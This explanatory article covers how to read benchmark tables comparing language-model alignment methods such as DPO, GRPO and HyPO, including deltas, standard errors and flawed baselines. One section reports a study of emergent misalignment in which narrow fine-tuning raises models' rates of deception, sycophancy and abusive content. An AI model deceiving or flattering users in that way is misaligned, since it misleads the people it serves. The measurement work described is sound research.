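# Comparing alignment methods in benchmark tables by their change from the base model

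## What does a comparison table for alignment methods contain?

An alignment method is a training procedure meant to make a language model behave as its developers or users want, for example by following instructions, answering truthfully, or refusing to help with a crime. The evidence for a new method is usually a table meant to show that it outperforms older ones. Each row is a model trained in a particular way, and each column is a test. How much a reader can conclude from the scores depends on which model each method started from, how much data and computation it used, and who ran the tests and how, most of which is not in the table.

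### Base models and post-training

Every model in the table starts as a pretrained model, which a developer has trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Such a model continues a text and doesn't really answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush's name, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, responds with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

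Post-training is all the training a model gets after pretraining, and it can change benchmark scores substantially. When the Allen Institute for AI released a second version of its small model OLMoE Instruct, with new post-training and most of the pretraining unchanged, the model's average over popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

For a comparison table, the useful meaning of "base model" is the model before the method under test is applied. The deltas (changes in score) are measured from that model, which may already have had a good deal of post-training. Lambert, like many people in the field, uses the term for the pretrained model instead.

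Three post-training methods are very common. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. It uses the same objective as pretraining but computes the loss only on the response tokens, so the model learns to write responses rather than questions.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss measures this change against a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model at the start of training. The loss on a pair is −log σ(β(m − m₀)), where m is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and m₀ is the same quantity under the reference model. The logistic function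 σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the researcher sets. Unlike older methods, DPO does not first train a separate reward model to imitate the judge.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own responses. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts at a maths problem are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25, so each right answer gets an upward push three times as strong as the downward push on each wrong one.

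DPO alone has many variants, and Lambert thinks the choice among them matters far less than the initial model and the data. He puts DPO only slightly behind reinforcement learning in comparisons on controlled data. If he is right, a difference in starting model or data between two rows can easily affect the scores more than the difference in method the table is meant to show.

### What a benchmark score is

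A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for grading the answers. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes two ways to grade questions that have a known answer. The evaluator can compare the probabilities the model assigns to options A, B, C and D, without having it write anything. Alternatively, the model writes out an answer, and a program extracts the final result and checks it against the key. Another language model usually grades the answers to open-ended questions.

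Most scores are percentages, and higher is usually better. Safety papers add two scores for which lower is better: the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests a model complies with) and over-refusal (the share of harmless requests it refuses).

Lambert argues that a benchmark score measures the model together with the prompt, the sampling settings, the grader and the software that runs the model. He gives the example of three bugs in vLLM, a program for running language models, which held the model Kimi K2's success rate at calling tools below 20%. After the fixes it was 99.9%, with the same weights. He also notes that a mismatch in the prompt format can take a model from 60% on a maths benchmark to almost nothing. The surrounding software and its settings are usually called the evaluation harness, and two scores from different harnesses may differ for reasons unrelated to training.

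### The parts of a table

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a typical method paper. It proposes HyPO (Hybrid-DPO), which changes one term in the DPO loss. Yuan, Yu and colleagues argue that DPO weakens its updates too early on pairs where the reference model prefers the wrong response. For example, with β = 1, a reference margin of m₀ = −3 and a current margin of m = −1, the model in training still prefers the rejected response. But because it has improved on the reference, DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.12 in the update. HyPO replaces m₀ with zero whenever m₀ is negative, which raises the pair's weight to 0.73.

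Yuan and colleagues' main table has nine rows for each starting point, one for HyPO and one for each of eight other methods, including DPO. It has no row for the model before any of these methods is applied. On AlpacaEval 2.0, starting from Mistral-7B, DPO scores 22.6 and HyPO 32.8, so a reader can see that HyPO is ahead of DPO but not how much either method improved the model. The word "Base" over some of the columns means only that they put a pretrained model through SFT before applying the nine methods. For calculating deltas, the base model is the one that came out of SFT.

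The metric columns in the main table report win rates on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. A win rate is the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to that of a fixed opponent. Both benchmarks use a version of GPT-4 as the judge, but each uses a different version of GPT-4 as the opponent, so a 30 on one is not equivalent to a 30 on the other. AlpacaEval appears twice, once as a raw win rate and once corrected for length, because automatic judges tend to favour longer answers.

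Many tables print an arrow beside each metric's name, up if higher is better and down if lower is better. Some authors also use arrows to show which way a score moved. Yuan and colleagues print no arrows, and readers hardly need them for win rates. Readers do need them in a table that includes both maths accuracy, where higher is better, and attack success rate, where lower is better.

A figure in brackets after a score, as in "52 (−8)", is normally the delta, the method's score minus the base model's. The baseline is worth checking because it can be another method. HyPO's headline average improvement of 41.2%, for example, is measured against DPO, not the base model. It is also a relative change; in the main table, HyPO scores an average of about nine percentage points higher than DPO.

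Authors set the best figure in a column in bold and often underline the second best. This formatting shows rank but not the size of the gap. HyPO's score is bold in one column where it leads SimPO, a method that uses no reference model, by 38.9 to 38.4, and in another where it leads by 47.9 to 40.0.

The HyPO paper's second table, on general abilities, does include a row for the initial model, along with an average column. HyPO's average is above the initial model's in all four settings, by between 1.2 and 3.9 points, but its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, is lower in all four, by between 0.6 and 4.5 points. The average still rises because of large gains on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and, in three settings, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Yuan and colleagues conclude that HyPO maintains or improves performance on every task relative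 to competing methods, but their own GSM8K figures seem to contradict this, since HyPO scores lower than DPO and SimPO with both Llama models. The TruthfulQA gains may also be unreliable, because all the methods used a training dataset called UltraFeedback, which Lambert reports the Tülu 3 team found to be contaminated with TruthfulQA questions. This would not favour HyPO over DPO, since both used the same data, but it could inflate the change from the initial model for both.

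Authors use footnotes and captions to explain abbreviations, name the judge, and mark with a dagger or an asterisk any row they did not produce themselves. These marks are important but easy to miss.

### Where a row comes from

Researchers can add a row to a table in three ways. The first is to train a model with the rival method themselves, using their own data and base model, and evaluate it with their own harness. This controls the most, but the score still depends on how well they implemented somebody else's method and how hard they tried to tune it, and they have an interest in the outcome. DPO shows how much tuning can matter. Lambert recalls that for months after the paper appeared in May 2023, nobody had trained a model of much consequence with it, and that the models that changed this all depended on finding a lower learning rate. A researcher who reran DPO in good faith in the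 summer of 2023 could therefore have reported a poor score.

Authors can also download a released checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that the inventors of the rival method trained, and run only the tests themselves. Every row is then tested with the same harness, and the rival method has been tuned by people who wanted it to succeed. But the original team may have used different data or more of it, started from a slightly different model, or tried fifty settings when the other methods in the table were given four.

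Authors may also copy the number from another paper. This requires no new training or evaluation, and it may be the only option if the original team released neither code nor model. But it leaves both training and evaluation uncontrolled, so a different prompt, another version of the judge or a software bug can be mistaken for a difference between methods. Lambert advises treating comparisons between laboratories as "directional at best", and this applies to a copied row even when it appears directly above the authors' own result.

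### "Fair comparison" in the HyPO paper

Yuan and colleagues say that they follow the settings of earlier papers closely to make the comparison comprehensive and fair. The main models are Mistral-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024), each in a pretrained version and a version that its developer had tuned to follow instructions. The preference data are UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 training samples, and for the instruction-tuned models they use the edition released by SimPO's inventors. The SFT data, training code, benchmarks, GPT-4 judge and sampling temperatures also have precedents in earlier papers. One small change is a newer release of vLLM, which doesn't make the comparison less fair as long as it is used for every row.

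Fairness here means that the methods share their starting points, preference data, one epoch of training (one pass through the data) and a batch size of 128. For each method it reproduced, the team also ran a small search over two learning rates and two values of β, and chose the settings with the lowest loss on held-out data. This is a reasonable standard and probably better than average. However, the team also used "some of the checkpoints released by" the SimPO group without saying which rows these are, and it did not run the search for those rows itself.

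In the main table, HyPO's reference model had already gone through SimPO training, whereas DPO usually uses the plain SFT model. HyPO also gets an extra margin in its loss. A reader who looks only at this table will credit the whole gain to the one-line change that the paper is about. Yuan and colleagues also ran a stricter test of that change on Llama-3-8B, with the same SFT model as starting point and reference, identical settings and no extra margin. DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval is 24.3. HyPO reaches 28.8 in the strict test and 34.7 in the main table, so the change accounts for 4.5 points of the 10.4-point gap. Averaged over both Llama models and both kinds of win rate, it accounts for 4.7 points of 8.9. Both comparisons are honest, but the main table measures the combined effect of the change, the reference model and the margin.

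### An invented example

Suppose methods A and B are both meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and both start from the same base model. The figures below are invented percentages.

| Invented data | Maths accuracy ↑ | Attack success rate ↓ | Over-refusal ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 40 | 5 |
| Method A (1,000 examples, three epochs) | 58 | 20 | 9 |
| Method B (40,000 examples, three epochs) | 52 | 8 | 25 |

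B has by far the lowest attack success rate, and A is ahead on everything else. Choosing between them means deciding how many more refused harmless requests and how much lost maths accuracy are acceptable in exchange for blocking more attacks. Before making that choice, readers need to know whether the differences are real. A two-point difference in maths accuracy might disappear if the test were run again, and the 60 in the first row depends on the quality of the prompt and the answer parser used to produce it.

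The row labels show that both methods trained for three epochs, but A had 1,000 examples and B had 40,000, so their training was not necessarily equal. The table can't show whether A and B would perform alike with the same number of examples. It also omits how long the examples were, how much computation each run took, and how many runs were tried before these two were chosen. No footnote states whether the same team trained both models. An average column would be hard to interpret, because one column's arrow points up and the other two point down.

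## How is a change from the base model calculated, and how certain is it?

In the invented table, method A lowers the attack success rate from 40% to 20%. An author can truthfully report this as a fall of 20 percentage points, a fall of 50%, or a 33% rise in the rate of safe responses.

### Absolute, relative and headroom-normalised change

Write s₀ for the base model's score, s for the score after training with the method, and s* for the best possible score, which is 100 for maths accuracy and 0 for attack success. The usual formulas are:

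- absolute delta = s − s₀
- relative change = (s − s₀) / s₀
- headroom-normalised change = (s − s₀) / (s* − s₀)

The absolute delta is the difference from the base model's score, in percentage points. The relative change is that difference as a share of the base model's score. The headroom-normalised change is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so 0% means no change and 100% means a perfect score. It is positive when the result improves, even on metrics where lower is better.

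| Invented data | Absolute delta (points) | Relative change | Headroom-normalised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, maths accuracy ↑ | −2 | −3% | −5% |
| Method A, attack success rate ↓ | −20 | −50% | +50% |
| Method A, over-refusal ↓ | +4 | +80% | −80% |
| Method B, maths accuracy ↑ | −8 | −13% | −20% |
| Method B, attack success rate ↓ | −32 | −80% | +80% |
| Method B, over-refusal ↓ | +20 | +400% | −400% |

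If we count safe responses instead of successful attacks, Method A raises them from 60% to 80%. The absolute delta is still 20 points, and the headroom-normalised change is still 50%, because A gained 20 of the 40 points available. But the relative change is now 20/60, or 33%. An author can therefore report a larger relative change by counting whichever outcome was rarer in the base model.

Relative changes are also less certain when the base model's rate is low. A's 80% rise in over-refusal, from 5% to 9%, is four more refusals per hundred harmless requests. If the test had 100 requests, the base model refused five of them, and it might easily have refused three or seven of another hundred. With A still at 9%, the rise would then be 200% or 29%.

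Headroom normalisation works poorly when a method makes a score worse. It still compares the change with the distance to the best score, even though the score has moved in the other direction, and the result can fall far below −100%, as it does for B's over-refusal.

### When deltas and raw scores give different rankings

If two methods start from the same base model and the same harness produces all the scores, their deltas rank them exactly as their raw scores do:

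(s_A − s₀) − (s_B − s₀) = s_A − s_B

When methods start from the same base model, subtracting its score from each method's score doesn't change their ranking. Relative and headroom-normalised changes preserve the ranking too, because each divides every method's delta by the same number. The deltas therefore add nothing to the scores for deciding which method came out best. They do show whether a method improved on the base model, and by how much, provided that the authors measured the base model properly.

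When two methods start from different base models, the gap between their raw scores equals the gap between their deltas plus the gap between their base models' scores. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested many small models that other groups had trained to reason about maths in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Three of their results on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, show how far a ranking by raw score can differ from a ranking by delta. Oat-Zero and DeepScaleR are both reinforcement learning methods.

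| Method and base model | Base score | Score after training | Delta | Headroom-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7 | 73.5 | +21.8 | 45% |
| Oat-Zero on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 | 79.4 | +15.1 | 42% |
| DeepScaleR on R1-Distill-1.5B | 84.9 | 87.8 | +2.9 | 19% |

Ranking by delta exactly reverses the ranking by score, and neither ranking shows which method is better. Oat-Zero appears twice, and its delta is almost seven points larger on the weaker model. DeepScaleR starts from R1-Distill-1.5B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after SFT. Its delta would be 36 points instead of three if measured from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, although some of that would come from a higher limit on answer length in the test.

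### Headroom normalisation in practice

Headroom normalisation is meant to make changes comparable when the starting points differ. A recent example is EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment introduced in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Emergent misalignment is a model's tendency to misbehave on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on something narrow, such as insecure code. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. They measured how often each model showed each of eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and abusive content, before and after fine-tuning.

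Their formula is (r − r₀)/(1 − r₀), where r₀ and r are the rates of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning. The headroom here is the distance to the worst possible rate, since they want to know how much worse a model gets, and a positive number means misbehaviour increased. They normalise because the base rates differ so much. The base models almost never express anti-human views, but in the deception test they deceive in 40% to 70% of scored responses, which leaves much less room for an increase.

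Raw and headroom-normalised changes are both reasonable measures, but they rank Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B differently. Averaged over the 13 datasets, fine-tuning raises deception by 14.1 points in Qwen and 12.3 points in Gemma, so Qwen looks more susceptible. But Gemma started at 70% deception and Qwen at 57%, which left Gemma less room to rise. Normalised by this headroom, Gemma's rise is larger, at 0.425 compared with 0.334 for Qwen. The raw change measures how many more deceptive responses a user would meet, while the normalised change is roughly the share of the model's remaining honesty that fine-tuning removed.

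Domingues and colleagues also publish the base rates and the raw differences, so readers can check the effect of normalising. This matters most for deception, where the headroom is smallest. At Gemma's base rate, dividing by the headroom multiplies the raw difference, and any error in it, by 3.4. For anti-human views, the headroom is almost 100%, so normalising changes almost nothing.

A plain relative change would have been useless for some of these behaviours, because it is undefined when the base rate is zero, and enormous and mostly dependent on the base rate when that rate is close to zero. For example, the rate of abusive content rises by 31 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B, from a base of 0.5%, and by 63 points in Ministral-3-14B, from 1.8%. The relative rise is about 60-fold for Llama and 35-fold for Ministral, although Ministral's rate rose by twice as many points.

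The same problem affects one of Domingues and colleagues' robustness checks. They recalculated each model's overall shift with 15 combinations of grading thresholds and divided the standard deviation of the results by their mean. This ratio is between 0.03 and 0.12 for seven models but 0.63 for Qwen3.8-27B. That model's overall shift is only 0.001, so even a tiny variation is large by comparison, and they say that a relative measure isn't meaningful there.

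### The standard error of a score

All these formulas ignore the uncertainty in the scores themselves. A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally good questions would have given a somewhat different average. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) therefore treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error estimates how far a score typically falls from the score the model would get on the whole pool. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions.

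Papers on reasoning models often use AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 questions, as a benchmark. A model that answers nine of them correctly scores 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 14% to 46%, so the model could be rather weak or could solve nearly half of such problems.

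Even this interval may be too narrow. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many observations follow a bell curve, but 30 observations is not many. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such intervals usually understate the uncertainty badly on small benchmarks, and they recommend other methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if none of 30 attacks succeeds, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certainly safe. Yet if 9% of attacks succeed against a model on average, all 30 would still fail about one time in 17.

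### The standard error of a delta

Let a be the trained model's score on a question and b the base model's, each either 1 or 0. The delta is the average of a − b over the n questions, and its variance (the square of its standard error) is

Var(delta) = [Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)] / n

If each model had answered a different set of questions, the covariance would be zero and the variances would add. For two models near 30% on 30 questions each, the standard error would be √(0.007 + 0.007), or 11.8 points. The delta would have to reach about 23 points, or seven questions out of 30, to be significant at the conventional 5% level.

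In most tables, both models answered the same questions. The covariance between their scores is then usually positive, because questions that are hard for the base model tend to be hard for the model trained from it. An easy set of questions raises both scores, and subtracting question by question removes most of this shared effect. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires only the results for each question and no further testing.

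Suppose the base model gets 9 of 30 questions right and the trained model gets 12, so the delta is 10 points. If training fixed four questions and broke one, the paired standard error is 7.2 points. If it fixed seven and broke four, the standard error is 10.9 points. The unpaired formula gives 12.2 points in both cases. The gain isn't significant in either case, and a reader can't tell the two cases apart from a table that prints only 30% and 40%.

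How much pairing reduces the standard error depends on what changed between the two tests. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports that, for models tested on images before and after alteration, pairing cut the standard error by about 40% for ordinary digital corruption, but by under 10% for an extreme condition in which the altered scores hardly varied. Pairing should also help little when a safety method pushes attack success close to zero, because scores that are nearly always zero vary too little to covary much with the base model's scores.

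*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Readers who have only the table can therefore estimate the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of questions, and be suspicious of any delta smaller than twice that. If the maths test had 500 questions, the standard error would be 2.2 points, so Method A's two-point loss could easily be noise. With 5,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and the loss would probably be real. Wang's evidence comes entirely from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold for a score like over-refusal when another model does the grading.

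The formulas assume that questions are independent, but they often aren't. Reading tests have several questions about one passage, and safety tests may include several wordings of the same harmful request. Miller recalculated standard errors for Anthropic models to account for these clusters of related questions. The adjusted standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading benchmark, and almost twice the simple one on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in many languages.

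Deltas in the same column also share the base model's error. If the base model scored low by chance, every delta in the column is too large by the same amount. Two methods should therefore be compared using the paired standard error of the difference between their scores, which does not depend on the base model, and not by checking whether the error bars on their deltas overlap. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired formula to more than two models. The extension is necessary for a table with nine rows because, with so many comparisons, some differences will look real by chance.

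### Noise from questions and noise from answers

Language models usually sample their answers, so a model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Wang splits the variance of a score into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently. Sampling K answers to each question and averaging them divides the prediction noise by K but does not change the data noise. Pairing, which compares two models on the same questions, cancels part of the data noise but not the prediction noise, because the random variation in each model's answers is independent of the other's.

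Pairing and averaging therefore work best together. Wang gives the example of models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems. With neither remedy, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either remedy alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

According to Miller's formula for planning a test, detecting a true difference δ 80% of the time at the 5% level takes about 7.85 × V/δ² questions, where V is the variance of the difference on a single question. His example assumes questions spread evenly across all difficulties, two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, no prediction noise, and a difference of three points. He calculates that this takes 969 questions, but he uses V = 1/9 where his assumptions give V = 1/12, so the answer should be about 730. With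 prediction noise, the test needs about 3,600 questions with one sampled answer each, or about 1,000 with ten. Few benchmarks in alignment papers are large enough to detect a three-point change from single answers.

Some researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token and repeated runs agree, but this only hides the noise. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature to zero triples the data noise from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total noise at the normal temperature, and averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

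For the same reason, the spread over repeated runs shows only part of the uncertainty in a score. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A always gets 50 right and model B always gets 52. Repeating the test gives the same scores, but A could easily score higher than B on a new set of 100 questions, because the number each model gets right has a standard deviation of five across such sets.

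### Re-testing reasoning models

Hochlehnert and colleagues first ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on three maths benchmarks, changing only the random seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and AMC 2023, which has 40. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the true standard deviation for 30 independently sampled answers can't exceed about 9 points, and their later results contain none above 9.

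When the settings were varied one at a time, temperatures between 0 and 1 changed a model's average score by up to 15 points, and changes in top_p, a setting that excludes improbable tokens from sampling, changed it by up to 8. The same model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even though each score was averaged over several seeds. Some of that variation is probably sampling noise, because the average of ten runs can still be off by a point or two. Two evaluation harnesses gave one model the same score, 26.6, but gave another 22.2 and 17.7.

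The standard-error formula does not account for any of this variation in settings. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 2 points should be between 3.3 and 5 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published models with the same harness and the best sampling settings for each, using ten seeds for the small benchmarks and three for the larger ones. Several groups had applied reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B. Before this training, the model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, and 22.3% on AIME 2025. The table shows changes from the base model in percentage points. The standard errors in brackets are calculated from the published standard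 deviations and cover only prediction noise.

| Model trained from R1-Distill-1.5B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 (2.4) | −1.0 (2.1) |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 (2.9) | +0.4 (2.4) |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 (2.1) | +2.4 (2.6) |
| II-Thought | +3.3 (2.4) | +1.7 (2.1) |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 (2.3) | +1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 (2.0) | +4.7 (2.0) |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 (2.6) | +8.0 (2.1) |

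The developers of the Open-RS models claimed gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in those models or in STILL-3. They describe the gains of II-Thought and FastCuRL as modest, and only DeepScaleR's as robust. But according to a caption in the same paper, all the improvements fall within the base model's own range of variation on AIME 2024.

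Both statements can be true because they use different measures of uncertainty. A single run of the base model will sometimes reach DeepScaleR's average of 37%, which is less than two standard deviations above the base model's average. So a team that tested each model once could have found or missed any of these gains by luck. The average of ten runs varies much less, with a standard error of about 1.5 points for the base model. By that measure, DeepScaleR, FastCuRL and STILL-3 all clearly beat the base model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, despite the paper's conclusion about STILL-3.

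AIME 2025, a new set of 30 questions, is a partial check on whether the gains carry over to other questions. DeepScaleR's gain carries over almost intact, and FastCuRL's shrinks. Hochlehnert and colleagues take such shrinkage as a sign of overfitting to the older benchmark. They may be right, but STILL-3's gain fell from 6.0 to 1.7 points, and that drop has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so for any single model chance would explain the shrinkage nearly as well.

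Larger gains were still clear in the re-test. Oat-Zero's 7B model gained 15 points on MATH500, many times the spread between runs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 7.3% on AIME 2025, and OpenThinker, which was trained from it with SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model, scored 26.0%.

### Variation between training runs

The uncertainty discussed so far applies to one trained model. But a paper about a method usually claims that the training procedure works, and the same procedure with a different random seed produces a different model. If the true scores of such models have a standard deviation of τ, averaging over R training runs leaves a variance of τ²/R on top of the evaluation noise. Using more questions or sampling more answers doesn't reduce this variance. The base model is normally one fixed checkpoint, so it adds no variance from training, but in a comparison between two methods,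 both do.

Suppose a team trained method A four times and got maths scores of 55, 58, 59 and 60, on a benchmark so large that evaluation noise is negligible. The average is 58, two points below the base model's 60. With only four runs, the 95% interval is about 3.4 points either way, so A may not harm maths. If the team had trained only once, it could have reported anything from no loss to a five-point loss, depending on the run.

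Wang looked for this effect by comparing models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed added nothing beyond evaluation noise, about 5% of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. The share was higher on NQ, a question-answering benchmark, and lower on HellaSwag, which tests sentence completion. So we can't assume that training variation is negligible on a given benchmark or estimate it from results on another.

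Measuring the variation between training seeds requires repeating the training several times, and many teams don't. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset once. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the test questions, and by those intervals Qwen3-8B, with an overall shift of 0.236, is distinguishably more susceptible than Gemma-3-12B, with 0.220. They acknowledge that the intervals leave out variation between seeds, which could well be enough to reverse a gap this small. The Sober Look results have the same limit because each row covers one released checkpoint. DeepScaleR's checkpoint is better than its base model, but only further training runs would show how much of that gain the recipe reliably produces.

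## What happens when the baseline is measured or trained badly?

Standard errors account only for chance variation, so they don't reflect mistakes in the baseline. Such a mistake can make a new method look several times better than it is, and authors are less likely to look for a bug when a rival method scores low than when their own does.

If the harness scores the base model too low, the deltas from it will be too large, and a useless method can appear to work. If researchers train a rival method badly, the deltas may all be correct, but the new method is being compared with a weaker rival than it should be.

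Suppose a harness denies the base model h₀ points that a better harness would give it, and denies the trained model h points. Then

reported delta = delta in the better harness + (h₀ − h)

The delta is correct if the harness lowers both models' scores by the same amount. But the trained model often loses less than the base model (h < h₀), because reinforcement learning that rewards only answers a parser can read also teaches the model to write answers in that format.

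### Seven reinforcement learning papers

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Some reported large gains from surprisingly little, such as random rewards, a single training example, or rewards for the model's own confidence. The reviewers compared each paper's score for the starting model with the score in Qwen's official releases or in the Sober Look study. In most of the papers, the starting score was so much lower that the reviewers couldn't tell how much the training had achieved. In quite a few cases, even the paper's score for the trained model was lower than the outside score for the starting model.

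Where the papers described their settings, the reviewers guessed at what had gone wrong. The likely causes include prompts that ask for the wrong answer format, parsers that miss correct answers, sampling temperatures other than the recommended one, and tight limits on response length. Some papers also tested the starting model without worked examples in the prompt, whereas Qwen's official scores use them. Chandak and colleagues concede that this last comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training. That is a reasonable standard for a claim about reasoning, but the comparison doesn't give the change from the base model that a test with matched prompts would find.

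A length limit can hide a model's ability because an attempt cut off before the final answer gets no credit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines 32 problems that a trained model solved at least once and its base model never solved. On each problem, the base model left at least one attempt unfinished. The paper identifies 25 decisive steps in the trained models' solutions. All 25 already appeared in the base models' attempts, though 17 were stated but not carried through. Learning to finish is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than learning to solve new problems.

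### Strict and flexible answer parsing

A strict parser accepts an answer only in a prescribed form, for example after a particular marker. A flexible parser also looks elsewhere, perhaps taking the last number in the response. If a model ends its working with "so Anna has 12 apples left", a flexible parser finds the 12, but a strict one may find nothing and mark the response wrong.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) gives an extreme example. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct scores 62.9% with flexible parsing and 10.69% with strict parsing. The model can solve most of the problems, but the strict parser accepts only about one in six of its correct answers. A method that taught this model only the answer format could therefore raise its strict score by 52 points.

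Li calculates the deltas at this size from the strict score. SFT gains 7.7 points to reach 18.35%, DPO gains 3.8, and SimPO loses 3.8. Each of these changes could come from format alone. SFT would show the same gain if the model's ability were unchanged and the share of its correct answers in the accepted form rose from 17% to 29%. SimPO would show its loss if that share fell from 17% to 11%. The strict scores therefore can't show whether any of the three methods changed the model's ability at maths.

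The choice of parser can also change the gap between two methods. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scores 9.4 points higher than SFT with strict parsing. But Li notes that strict parsing understates the SFT model's accuracy by 3.9 points, and that SimPO scores 4.9 points higher with strict parsing than with flexible parsing. By those figures, the two methods would be less than a point apart with flexible parsing.

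Gains from learning the answer format can also be mistaken for generalisation. The developers of SimpleRL-Zoo, a set of models trained with reinforcement learning, reported higher scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and took them as evidence that the training had generalised. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) re-tests released models of this kind with several ways of reading the answers. For some pairs of base and trained models with a published gain, the outputs generated for the paper show no gain.

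### The wrong starting model

Authors can also use the wrong model as the baseline. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of multilingual post-training, describes this mistake in one of its own early comparisons. The team had trained a model with SFT and then reinforcement learning, but measured the deltas from a checkpoint one epoch older than the one reinforcement learning started from. After the correction, the gain on AIME 2025 fell from 40.0 points to 1.5, and a loss of 0.8 points on MMLU became a gain of 9.5.

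Nearly all the baseline scores matched an earlier set of results, so checking the scores did not expose the error. The team found it from the recorded path of the model file. Few papers print details that specific, so a reader could not have noticed the error.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained with an emphasis on maths. In the usual setup, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a response earns 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The team replaced this with less informative rewards. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to responses that match the answer the model gave most often before training, and a format reward gives 1 to any response that puts something in an answer box. An incorrect reward gives 1 only to responses that match a wrong answer, and a random reward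 gives 1 or 0 by coin toss.

The team reported a base model score of 49.4% on MATH500, while the Sober Look study measured the same model at 64.3%. The table shows the gains over each baseline in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Reward | Score after training | Gain from 49.4 | Gain from 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | +29.1 | +14.2 |
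| Majority vote | 76.5 | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect answer | 73.5 | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Format | 63.2 | +13.8 | −1.1 |

With the higher starting score, the gain from correct rewards halves and the gain from format rewards disappears. Random rewards still add 6.5 points, about three standard errors on 500 questions. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, makes the same subtraction from the gains the team first announced, which leaves about 5 points for random rewards and 15 for correct ones.

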